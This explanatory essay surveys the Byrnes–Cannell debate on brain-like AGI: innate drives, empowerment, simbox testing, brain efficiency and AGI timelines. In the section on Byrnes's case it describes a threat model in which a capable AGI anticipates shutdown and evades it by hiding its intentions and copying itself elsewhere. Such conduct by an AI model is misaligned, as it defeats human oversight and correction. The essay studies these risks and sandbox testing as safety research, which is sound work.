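# Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell on Brain-Like AGI and Its Safety

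## Who the two researchers are and what each argues

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, from learning a language to building a company. Brain-like AGI would do this using learning algorithms that resemble those of the human brain. AI safety researchers study how people could build and run such a system without a catastrophe, and much of their work is on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the motives its designers intended. If AGI turns out to be brain-like, neuroscience is directly relevant to alignment, because human brains are general learners and many people come to care about others.

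Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell have each spent years on brain-like AGI and its safety, mostly in posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Byrnes trained as a physicist and is a Research Fellow at Astera, a science non-profit, where he works on AGI safety with a focus on brain algorithms. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which attacks the pessimism of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Cannell gives his fields as neuroscience, deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks) and programming graphics processors. He also helped to build Vast.ai, a company that rents out graphics processors.

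On 28 November 2022, Byrnes published *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* on LessWrong. He had read Cannell's posts from 2010 to 2015 when he was new to the subject, and had since argued with him in various comment sections. He showed Cannell a draft before publishing and added Cannell's replies to the post in grey boxes, often placing objections directly below the relevant claims. Byrnes responds in a few of the boxes. The two continued the discussion in the comments, mainly about which human behaviours are innate, and other readers joined in.

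The boxes are important for understanding what Cannell thinks. For instance, Byrnes reports that Cannell had "mostly" agreed that the desire for social status has an innate basis, but in a box a few lines later Cannell attributes it to learning. Byrnes also warns that he is probably leaving out many points on which they already agree, so the post makes their views look further apart than they are.

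### Learning, reward and innate drives

Within-lifetime learning is what one brain or AI learns from its own experience, as opposed to what evolution or a programmer built in. In one kind, reinforcement learning, the learner acts, a reward function rates how well things are going, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The reward function therefore shapes what the learner comes to want. Byrnes treats the brain as roughly a system of this kind, though he admits to oversimplifying a bit. He uses "innate drives" to mean the parts of the brain's reward function that the genome specifies, such as pain avoidance or a taste for sweets. A liking for money is not an innate drive, because people develop it by using money to get other things they like.

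Cannell argues that the brain acquires nearly all its skills within a lifetime through one general algorithm, a view he named the universal learning machine in a 2015 post. On the opposite view, evolved modularity, the brain is a collection of separately evolved, innate, specialised abilities, with one algorithm for language, another for intuitive physics and another for social relations. Its best-known defenders include Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus. Cannell's view fits well with the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1970s proposal that the neocortex is more or less one arrangement of neurons repeated millions of times. Cannell's favourite evidence comes from brains that lack their usual input. In a blind person, for example, tissue that would normally process vision can process echolocation instead. This counts against an innate vision program in the cortex, but it is weak evidence about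 the older structures underneath, where Byrnes thinks the built-in part of the brain sits.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's possible actions can influence its future. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a goal that designers would not have to rework for every new task. Sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase empowerment in the same way, by giving the agent more options.

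The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. Picture the world as a noisy telephone line. The agent, starting in state s, sends in a sequence a of n actions, and after n steps a new state s′ comes out at the other end. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the actions:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over all action sequences and all resulting states, p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks a sequence, and p(s′) is the overall probability of ending in s′. Empowerment is the channel capacity of this line, the largest value that the mutual information can take over all ways of picking actions:

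E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Because of the maximum, E depends only on how the world responds to actions, not on which actions the agent actually takes.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so the mutual information equals the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of the resulting state. Entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing one sequence for each state and picking among them at random. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of reachable states, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. A piece on a grid that can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring squares has log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, in the open, but only log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, in a corner. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore move towards the middle of a room. Noise lowers empowerment. If eight buttons each led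 to a random one of the eight states, the agent would have many possible futures but 0 bits of control over them. Empowerment is also zero after death, because every action then leads to the same state.

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its own later sensor readings. Cannell prefers to measure it between actions and later world states. His *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (October 2022) explains that an agent in front of a mirror has great influence over what it sees but hardly any over the world. He also points out that the basic formula overstates the agent's power. Some string of keystrokes, typed now, would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the formula counts that wealth as within reach even though nobody could work out the string. A usable version would have to count only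 the actions that a limited mind could find.

In much of the exchange, "empowerment" has a looser meaning, which Byrnes words as "having lots of options in the future". He is not sure that anyone can yet define the empowerment of all humanity well enough to say what a future that maximizes it would look like.

### Cannell's case

Cannell set out his argument most fully in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". He begins with the claim that brains are general learners already near the physical limits of efficient computation, so that no redesign could improve them on one measure without making them worse on another. He sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain made larger. In 2023 he estimated the difference at about ten times more computation spent on learning, with a factor of three from size, another factor of three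 from a longer childhood, and the rest from small adjustments.

If that is right, engineers who pursue efficiency will arrive at a similar design, and Cannell thinks the history of deep learning fits this pattern. He equates the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with fast-changing synapses. He also cites networks that were trained only to predict the next word and whose internal activity closely tracks activity in the language areas of the human brain.

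Cannell next argues that AGI minds will be familiar to us. A general learner is determined by its goal, its architecture and its training data, and he expects the first two to be much the same in any highly capable system. He expects the data to come from humans, so he thinks AGIs will be our "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. By 2023 he was citing language models as confirmation, arguing that training a network on the internet amounts to training it to imitate the outputs of many human brains.

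Familiar does not mean safe, as Cannell says himself, and the last step has to carry most of the weight. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but no signal in the brain reports reproductive success, and offspring come decades too late to teach an infant anything. Cannell thinks a drive for empowerment, together with curiosity, fills the gap, because knowledge and options help with nearly any distant goal. Left to itself such a drive would produce people who pile up wealth and rarely raise children. Sexual attraction, empathy and love pull it back, imperfectly, and well enough for the species to flourish. Engineers could copy the arrangement. They would start an agent on its own empowerment, let it learn models of the others around it, and then connect those models to its goals so that by adulthood it works for the others. (How to make that connection is a problem with its own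 proposed solution, correlation-guided proxy matching, in which a crude innate detector finds and attaches to the richer learned concept that fires along with it.)

Cannell responds to the objection that evolution also produced ruthless people. He argues that a broken laptop does not show that computers cannot work, and that designers can aim to match the most altruistic humans on record.

Cannell argues that an AI should aim to empower people rather than target their values directly. He reasons that people who want very different things still want health, wealth and options, so an AI could serve them all without a detailed model of what each one values. A selfish AGI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise. Both would seek knowledge and resources along the way, so nobody could tell them apart by their words and deeds alone. He therefore proposes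 testing them in a simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", a sealed virtual world in which agents grow up without knowing that anyone is testing them, while human judges can look into their thoughts. He argues that engineers already test nuclear weapons in simulation and that AGI is probably more dangerous.

In the comments under his 2023 post, Cannell put his probability of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, compared with more than 50% for Yudkowsky, but agreed that AI is the dominant risk humanity faces. If AI does end the human species, he expects it to happen through slow economic displacement.

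### Byrnes's case

Byrnes accepts much of Cannell's picture of the brain, but only for some regions. He looks for large general learning algorithms in the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus, amygdala and thalamus. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he looks for many small circuits, each specified by the genome and each with a particular useful function. For example, one cluster of cells in the hypothalamus orchestrates behaviour related to hunger. The Asterisk magazine essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his scheme as a learning subsystem, comparable to a neural network that starts from random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets its goals and rewards.

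On this view, the learning part cannot supply motives by itself. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not start pursuing justice. Compassion in people must therefore trace back to the steering subsystem, just as hunger does.

Byrnes gave his current view of what this means for AI on 23 January 2026 in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of his long introductory series. He writes that the brain learns a model of the world and plans with it, using a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. If programmers invent it, their source code will have a slot for the reward function, where they can put anything. He argues that the wrong code will make the AGI callously indifferent to whether people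 live or die, and that no one knows what the right code would be.

Programmers today deal with bad reward functions by trial and error. They train the agent, look at what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change something. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well enough will foresee that its programmers might switch it off and will plan around that as it would any other obstacle, perhaps by hiding its intentions while it copies itself elsewhere. The argument applies only to an agent that cares about the state of the world weeks or months ahead. Byrnes accepts that an AGI could care about other things too, as people do, but he thinks an AGI without any such long-term preferences would get little done, and that a less careful competitor would soon overtake it.

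The good behaviour of today's chatbots does not reassure Byrnes, because he thinks it comes from learning to imitate human text. He expects that an agent that learns from reward would not have this advantage.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree more sharply about the importance of an AI's training environment than the 2022 post suggests. Cannell takes the goal and the architecture as largely settled in advance, and wrote that most of the remaining control over risk lies in what an AI gets to learn from. Byrnes's advice in 2026 is mostly to forget about the childhood environment. He argues that a brain-like AGI keeps learning after its release, as grown children do when they move to a distant city, and will settle into whatever suits its reward function in the real world. He calls brain-like AGI "a threat model, not a plan", whereas Cannell sees the likeness to the brain as a large part of the solution.

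In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes sets out a research programme that asks how the human reward function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. After years of work he has hypotheses, but he wants far more experimental data to test them, especially wiring maps of the relevant brain circuits.

### Common ground

Byrnes and Cannell largely agree on the route to AGI. Byrnes usually justifies studying brain-like designs by saying that safety researchers need contingency plans for any plausible kind of AGI, but he calls this a diplomatic cop-out. He actually believes that the researchers on broadly brain-like paths will probably succeed, and that everyone else will fail or drift towards those paths. He agrees with Cannell only about the learning algorithm. He thinks a thousand different reward functions could give the same algorithm a thousand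 wildly different sets of desires.

They also agreed in 2022 that existing chips and data centres were probably enough for AGI at a reasonable price, and that what was missing was knowledge of the right algorithms. Cannell estimated that an early system would need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors. They disagreed about how long it would take to discover those algorithms.

Even on human drives, Byrnes and Cannell agree more than one would expect from the length of their argument. Byrnes guessed that a full description of a person's reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program), and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Both want researchers to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AGI's source code. Cannell expects the existing neuroscience literature to help about as much as it has helped deep learning,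 but Byrnes has mostly not found answers to his questions in it.

Byrnes calls simbox testing "an excellent idea". He would like people to build the software and the habit of using it now, and he had already put secure sandbox software on his list of projects that someone could start immediately. He would use the tests as a layer of protection on top of other reasons to believe that an AGI is safe.

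## How much of human motivation is built in at birth

Byrnes and Cannell agree on roughly how long a description of the human reward function would be, but disagree about what it would contain. Cannell thinks most of the innate complexity is split about equally between sexual attraction and the social instincts behind altruism. He derives nearly everything else from two general signals, curiosity (the drive to seek out informative experiences) and empowerment. On his account, babies learn to move, to have fun and to care about status because these things bring them information or control. Byrnes agrees that curiosity is innate, but adds a long list of specific drives, including drives for status, play and even standing up.

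Byrnes accepts that most innate drives tend to increase empowerment. Fear of heights, for example, keeps people from falling off cliffs, and staying alive preserves their options. But he thinks the term "empowerment" adds nothing to the explanation, since preventing falls is already reason enough for the fear to have evolved. He also doubts that an infant could work out what would empower it, since even adults often gain power without understanding how. A quick-tempered person, for example, may gain power because others learn not to provoke them, without ever having thought about reputation.

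Cannell replies that a baby has to learn to control many things it can't see directly, including the positions of its own limbs and the beliefs of its parents. A general learning signal doesn't distinguish between limbs and beliefs, so the process that gives a baby control of its arms also leads it to try to influence what its parents think. Status-seeking, he argues, develops from this. This is a good argument that a general drive would produce some interest in other people's opinions, but it doesn't rule out a specific drive for status as well.

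### Telling innate behaviour from learned behaviour

In the comments under the 2022 post, Byrnes listed three possible explanations for a common behaviour that increases empowerment. People may have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing and sex. They may have learned from experience that it pays off, as with checking the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have reasoned it out or picked it up from others, which is how people who have never been to prison know to avoid it. He then proposed five kinds of evidence for deciding disputed cases:

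- An animal does it before it has had any chance to learn. Baby mice that have never seen a bird run away from an incoming one the first time.
- The benefit comes too late for trial and error to reveal it.
- The behaviour is heritable, in a way that general intelligence doesn't explain.
- People do it even when it brings them no power. They get angry at fictional characters and inanimate objects, for example.
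- It comes with a specific involuntary reaction or brain circuit. An injection of the neuropeptide AgRP, for instance, makes an animal hungry.

Cannell accepted that the mouse's reaction is probably innate. The innate part is much simpler than a concept of birds, though. Byrnes describes it as a detector that responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the visual field.

Cannell answered the list with a general model of an intelligent agent. The agent has a world model W, which learns by predicting what comes next. A planner P uses W to simulate courses of action and scores them with a utility function U. A value function V quickly estimates how well each action will turn out in the long run, and an action function A picks actions that V rates highly. The planner's job is to train V, so that slow deliberation gradually turns into habit. In this model, innate behaviour comes from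 what U, V and A contain at birth. Learned behaviour comes from V and A after the planner has trained them, and reasoned behaviour from the planner working on a new problem.

Cannell argues that inborn content in V and A becomes less useful as a brain does more learning. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations of lifetime learning, ten thousand times as many as a cat's brain, so humans should depend far more on what they learn. This argument applies to V and A, but Byrnes's innate drives belong mainly to the reward function, which corresponds to U, and Cannell also says that U needs something innate to get started. A large brain could therefore have an inborn wish to walk without any inborn skill at walking.

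Byrnes also objected to putting everything in one learning system. He thinks that W and V start out random and that separate machinery in the brainstem produces most newborn behaviour. He compared it to a robot with a learning system and a small fixed program that takes over when the battery runs low and drives the robot to its charger. People wouldn't normally call that program the learning system's prior knowledge. Cannell agreed about the brainstem but counted its contribution as inborn content in V and A, so they differed here mostly over how to classify it.

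Byrnes's first argument that the desire for status is innate rests on heritability. If people wanted status only because it helps them get other things, he argued, it would be odd for some to want it so much more than others. He was fairly sure that these differences depend on genes and sex, but not much on family upbringing or intelligence, though he cited no studies. Cannell replied that genes could set how heavily curiosity weighs against empowerment. A very curious child would then care less about status, even if no gene affected the desire for status specifically. This reply works because both theories predict that caring about status will be heritable. Better evidence for an innate desire would be a spot in the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes people feel high-status, but in 2022 Byrnes knew of none.

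### Why young animals play-fight

Play-fighting presumably makes an animal a better fighter as an adult, but that benefit may be years away. Byrnes therefore thinks that no animal could discover the benefit by trial and error, and that the desire to play must be innate.

Cannell replied that the point of empowerment is to secure distant benefits, because having options now is a good stand-in for doing well later. As an example, he described a chasing game between his young dog and young cat. The dog tries to tackle the cat, and if it succeeds, it pins the cat down and teases it. At first, each chased the other about equally often. Over time the cat learned that it nearly always lost the wrestling and ended up helpless, so it began running away and attacking only from safe places. Cannell finds it simpler to explain this with one general dislike of helplessness than with a separate innate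 drive for every bad situation. He allowed that some of the fighting skill is probably instinctive. He also thought that the animals' restraint might need its own explanation, perhaps something like empathy, since the cat never fully extends its claws and neither animal bites hard.

Byrnes objected that this explains how the cat behaves during the game but not why the game starts. A kitten on a comfortable couch has no reason to think it will ever need to fight. He also pointed to the signals animals use to show they are playing, such as laughter in humans and the "play bow" in dogs, which are much the same across a species and fairly arbitrary. Cannell explained again that being pinned leaves few options, so the cat's planner comes to rate that state as bad. When the cat later walks into a room and sees the dog, it picks the escape route that keeps the most options open. But this explanation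 is also about escaping. Byrnes asked why two animals with nothing to compete for don't ignore each other, and why animals with something to compete for don't fight in earnest.

Byrnes's argument is stronger here. Cannell could attribute play-fighting to curiosity, since wrestling a littermate is informative, but a general drive to seek information wouldn't lead every dog to make the same play bow.

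The experimental evidence is less clear-cut. Byrnes cited evidence that rats without a cortex still play with each other, which suggests that the urge to play comes from deeper in the brain. However, these rats still have a striatum and a cerebellum, and Byrnes counts both among the parts of the brain that learn. Cannell objects that small-brained mammals rely less on the cortex, whereas the human cortex does almost everything, so rats are a poor guide to people. He was talking about motor skills, and the same is less obviously true of motives.

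### Why baby bats flap their arms

Newborn bats flap their arms constantly, while newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes took this as evidence that each species has innate drives to practise particular movements. He didn't see how a general calculation of empowerment could tell a newborn which ones to practise, because whether something is empowering depends on what happens later, and a newborn, unlike an adult, can't guess that. Lock picks, for example, might be useful in a city but are just extra weight on a remote mountain.

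Cannell thought that differences in their bodies explain most of why bats flap and human babies flail. Simulated agents that maximise their options learn to balance pendulums and walk on two legs without any reward for doing so. He expected such an agent to flap if it had a bat's long, extensible arms and to flail if it had a baby's short, stubby ones. He added that bats might have some inborn tendency to flap that learning then improves. He also thought that humans would probably learn to walk faster than they do if the brain came with much help built in. People can also learn to see through their tongues about as quickly as infants learn to see with their eyes.

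Byrnes answered that an animal with an empowerment drive does what it has come to believe, implicitly or explicitly, is empowering, whether or not it actually is. In the formula for empowerment, the probabilities p(s′|a) have to come from the animal's own model of the world. A newborn bat's model presumably doesn't include flying, so flapping and lying still should seem about equally pointless to it. Cannell had already said that these estimates depend on current knowledge, so he can hardly reject Byrnes's principle. His simulated walkers show that an agent can learn to walk from a general drive, but not whether real babies learn that way.

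Byrnes thinks bats flap far too much for random exploration to explain it, though it could explain a few flaps. He assumed that bats raised away from other bats would flap too, and admitted he hadn't checked. If they don't, his example is much weaker.

Byrnes also imagined two learners with identical bodies and the same general empowerment reward, one of which gets an extra reward for a few movements that suit its body, such as standing. He expected that one to learn faster and more reliably, and thought evolution would have produced similar rewards. Human newborns do have a stepping reflex long before they can walk. Cannell had argued that the brainstem has no room for rewards covering everything a person can learn. Byrnes replied that it needs only a few, and that people can learn ballet and touch-typing without any innate help specific to those skills. By then he suspected that he and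 Cannell did not really disagree, since both thought empowerment explained some but not all behaviour.

### How a crude detector finds a learned concept

If the genome specifies particular drives, it must also specify some way to recognise their objects. Byrnes and Cannell's disagreement about landscapes shows how hard that is. Some evolutionary psychologists think that people are born with a liking for savannas with water and scattered trees. Byrnes finds this likely, because an animal in the wrong habitat often dies before it can learn better. Cannell doubts it and thinks that a river view appeals because it keeps changing and so keeps providing information. But they agree that nobody is born with a detector for trees or water. Byrnes proposes only that people enjoy scenes that score highly on some simple visual formula, which he places in the superior colliculus, a small, low-resolution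 visual area in the brainstem. Because he can't say what the formula is, his theory doesn't predict which pictures people will hang on their walls, and the surveys of popular art can't settle whether the preference is innate.

There is some evidence that the superior colliculus contains an innate face detector, which really responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. That is far too crude to recognise a friend. Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching, set out in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, explains how it could still be useful. With faces as the example, it works like this:

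1. The genome builds the crude detector in an old part of the brain.
2. The cortex starts out more or less random and learns by predicting its inputs. In time, some of its neurons come to represent people. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons these will be.
3. When a face comes into view, the detector and those neurons tend to fire together. The old circuit uses the correlation to find the neurons and connect to them.
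4. The learned concept can now set off the innate reaction by itself, even when the detector is silent, as when someone hears a familiar voice. The reaction also becomes more accurate as the concept improves.

Cannell thinks the matching has to happen during a critical period early in life and depends on the animal having fairly normal experiences. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to a large moving thing nearby, normally its mother. If a person is there instead, the gosling follows the person.

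Cannell explains sexual attraction the same way, with simple detectors for human shapes and symmetry. Byrnes thinks something must solve this problem but isn't sure it's visual, and suggests smell could be involved.

Programmers who want an AI to care about people face the same difficulty as the genome. Cannell's plan depends on connecting an AI's goals to its models of other agents. The AI will learn these models anyway, because it has to predict the agents around it, but nobody knows beforehand where among billions of artificial neurons they will form. A crude detector could find them. Cannell also suggests a shortcut that evolution never had, in which researchers let one generation of agents develop, search their networks for the part that represents what others want, and install a pruned copy as the detector in the next generation.

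Byrnes has written about a similar mechanism, and thinks code for human-like social instincts would probably involve something like it. He also likes the shortcut, but would want a strong positive reason to believe it will work. Imprinting suggests how it could fail. If people in an AI's early environment always smile when they are well, the AI might attach its concern to the smiles.

### How much work is left

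Byrnes guessed in 2022 that human social instincts consist of about 30 separate innate reactions, and that Cannell would say about 5. He suspected that Cannell thought a bit of armchair reflection would produce a close enough answer. Cannell disagreed, saying that working out these mechanisms, then testing and improving them in simulated agents, is "much of the big research project". The two numbers don't mean much, since neither man defined what counts as one reaction. They differ more clearly in how they would spend their time. Cannell wants to build candidate mechanisms into artificial agents and see what happens, while Byrnes was reading technical studies of neuropeptide receptors in the lateral septum and felt pressed for time.

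In 2024 Byrnes published a sketch, since revised, of how human social instincts might work in the brain. It includes an innate signal tied to thinking about another person. He now calls this the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex and the way people turn towards an unexpected noise. These reactions are quick and involuntary, and they change attention and arousal together. He also says that the brain's hardwired signal of pleasure or displeasure draws on dozens to hundreds of "thought assessors", each of which learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as disgust, from what the person is thinking. Many of them have nothing to do with other people, so the figure isn't comparable with his earlier guess of 30, but it gives no reason to think the list of innate reactions is short.

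Byrnes has also pointed out that people's feelings toward one another range from compassion to indifference to pleasure in another's misfortune. Engineers who copied human social instincts without understanding them could copy the spite as well.

### Whether evolution is an encouraging precedent

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell gives a more general reason for confidence. He was answering the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had used human evolution as a warning. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on their genes through their own and their relatives' children. Yet once people were clever enough to understand this, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

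Cannell thinks Soares should look at the result, which he estimates is that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out that way. One commenter replied that intelligence may simply be rare, in which case the lack of ruins is weak evidence for his view.

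Another commenter, TekhneMakre, denied that evolution selects for large numbers. Suppose a gene increases its carriers' reproduction by a fraction s but harms the whole species in proportion to x, the share of members that carry it. If non-carriers have 1 − cx offspring each, where c measures the harm, then carriers have (1 + s)(1 − cx). Carriers always have 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every member has it. Average reproduction is then (1 + s)(1 − c). With s = 0.01 and c = 0.05 this is about 0.96, so a previously stable population shrinks by about 4% every generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it benefits the species. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, and that genomes have evolved defences against such selfish genes. TekhneMakre is right about what selection mostly favours, but Cannell's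 argument needs only the weaker claim that human intelligence hasn't been a disaster for human genes.

It is harder to show that this success tells us anything about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and evolution only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Training an AI, by contrast, changes the learned network directly. Pope was criticising pessimists like Soares, but the same difference weakens Cannell's optimistic use of the comparison. Byrnes also argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that human evolution isn't a great analogy for AGI.

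Even Cannell thinks the comparison fails in one important case. In a comment on a follow-up dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a reader asked about a single superintelligent AGI that cared about human welfare only as much as a random person cares about having descendants. Cannell compared this to one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard, and agreed that this left a high risk of doom. He expects many AIs to share power instead, each at least slightly on humanity's side, with their selfish aims cancelling out. That works only if their aims differ. Thousands of copies of one model trained with the same faulty reward function could all have the same wrong aim, and adding more copies wouldn't cancel it out.

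## Whether AGI will resemble the brain, and how soon it will come

All of this assumes that AGI will learn in roughly the way a brain does. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes two opposite views on whether it will. On the "giant universe" view, which he associates with Yudkowsky, there are vastly many possible AGI designs, and every human mind that has ever existed falls within a tiny speck among them. On the "unique solution" view, which he associates with Cannell, the things people want from AGI, such as planning and inventing, form a single problem that may have only one natural, practical solution. Evolution would then have found it already, and engineers would arrive at something similar.

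The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about possible designs and the other is about practical ones. Byrnes describes two designs that might work in principle but never will in practice. One would rerun all of animal evolution on a computer. The other is AIXItl, a cut-down version of a mathematical ideal of intelligence, which would need an absurd amount of computation.

Byrnes leans towards the view that the learning algorithm has a unique solution, though a bit less confidently than Cannell. He points out that people sometimes discover the same algorithm independently, as several did with the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. AI researchers have also developed methods and then found that evolution had arguably already produced them, such as temporal difference learning, in which a learner uses each new guess about future reward to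 correct the previous one. The likeness between artificial neural networks and real ones is weaker evidence, since AI researchers took that idea from neuroscience. Byrnes still gives some weight to how well artificial neural networks have done against less brain-like methods.

### What the learning algorithm leaves open

Byrnes thinks people talk past each other on this subject because they confuse the learning algorithm with the trained model, which is what the algorithm becomes after running on particular rewards and data. He is closer to the giant-universe view on trained models, as in his example of a thousand reward functions producing a thousand sets of desires. He adds that developers can, and by default will, choose rewards unlike those of any human or animal, such as a reward for making paperclips. The resulting AGIs might all behave alike for a while, since money and allies help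 with almost any goal.

Cannell expects much less variety. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he predicts that AGI will be closer to a simulated human than most people expect, and that it will need something like an upbringing. This fits his view that the goals of capable agents converge and that human data will make AGIs human-like.

This is the main reason the two men share a premise but differ in how worried they are. Cannell argues that a similar algorithm, objectives and data would produce a similar mind, but Byrnes doesn't grant that the objectives will be similar. Byrnes has the stronger argument here. Convergence applies to what agents want as a means to their other goals. It leaves open whose options an AGI is trying to increase, and Cannell himself treats that as the difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one. Culture doesn't settle the matter either, because an AGI could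 learn a great deal about kindness from human writing without caring about it, just as people born unable to feel pain learn what the word means without coming to feel it. Cannell's view is more plausible for systems that learn mostly by imitating human text, because they pick up human behaviour along with human knowledge.

### Whether the brain is close to physical limits

Another reason Cannell expects a unique solution is that he thinks the brain is already about as efficient as a computer can be. This also affects his view of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion" (quoted by the blogger jefftk in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 2026). How far an explosion could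 go depends partly on how much room for improvement is left.

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. If so, hardware could keep improving at ordinary rates for perhaps two decades after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is instead close to the limit, little room for improvement will remain once engineers match it, and takeoff should be slower.

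Cannell's calculation starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that this minimum is useless in practice because it applies only if the erasure takes forever or fails half the time. He thinks a fast, reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, 50 times as much.

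He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile uses this energy to pass a bit to the next. That comes to roughly 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, or about 10 with low voltages and heavy error correction, which is close to what engineers measure in real chips. The same method gives 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring. He treats synapses as small analogue multipliers and estimates that they need about the same amount of power as the wiring. The brain uses about 10 watts, so Cannell concludes that it is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a machine of its size.

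Byrnes had no strong opinion in 2022 on whether this was right, but asked why a very different algorithm couldn't reach the same limits. Merge sort and heapsort, for example, sort a list in quite different ways, and both come within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of comparisons. Cannell's analysis is more informative about hardware. He argues, for instance, that a slow machine with a large memory outperforms a fast one with a small memory on the same energy budget. Both men expect the first AGIs to run on ordinary chips such as graphics processors, and much later ones to use neuromorphic chips, which, like the brain, keep memory and processing in the same place. But a brain-like chip could run many different programs, with any reward function.

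In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) challenged Cannell's physics, pointing out that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, so even a very reliable erasure need not use much more energy than the Landauer limit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil's broader complaint was that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties, which future inventors might overcome, as a law of thermodynamics.

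Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase, as brains and current chips do. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, might one day do better, but hardly anyone is working on them. He agreed that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". This is a real concession, but it doesn't affect the part of his argument about the next few years.

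A contest that year also raised doubts about the conventional case. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced four winners, including Byrnes, who each received $150 for their technical arguments. Cannell contributed part of the prize money. One winner, spxtr, analysed a 100-metre coaxial cable that can carry about 160 billion bits per second and loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt input as heat. That loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. Such a cable is much too thick to fit on a chip, but Cannell's formula did not take thickness into account.

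Byrnes, drawing on his physics training, rejected the tile model. Copying a bit takes energy because two bits that could have differed are forced to match, which reduces the number of states the system can be in. But the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so neighbouring stretches never differ and there is nothing to copy.

The organiser, a self-described layman, judged the entries on what they added to the debate rather than on who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective and came away "much more skeptical". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

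Even if Cannell is right about energy, it may not matter much for takeoff. Byrnes said during the contest that a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. (At 10 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $1.50 an hour.) A commenter under DaemonicSigil's post similarly argued that an AI could get more computing power simply by having more chips made. Cannell answered that this takes time and money.

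Better software is another route to a fast takeoff, and Cannell admitted that his case for the efficiency of the brain's software was "softer and less quantitative". One commenter asked why a brain three times larger than a human's wouldn't unlock something new, if going from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's had unlocked language. Cannell thought it would bring new skills, but he doubted that size alone would produce another leap like language, which had let each person learn from the experience of everyone who came before. He expected the biggest effect of digital minds to come from their speed. That isn't entirely reassuring, since a large number of human-level researchers thinking much faster than people could speed up AI research a lot.

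### The forecasts of 2022

Since both men thought algorithms were what was missing, their forecasts depended on how long people would take to find them. Cannell gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not," he wrote, meaning that the main cost of a new idea in deep learning is the computing needed to test it. He expected the missing algorithms to be found once many groups around the world could afford to train a system on the scale of the brain.

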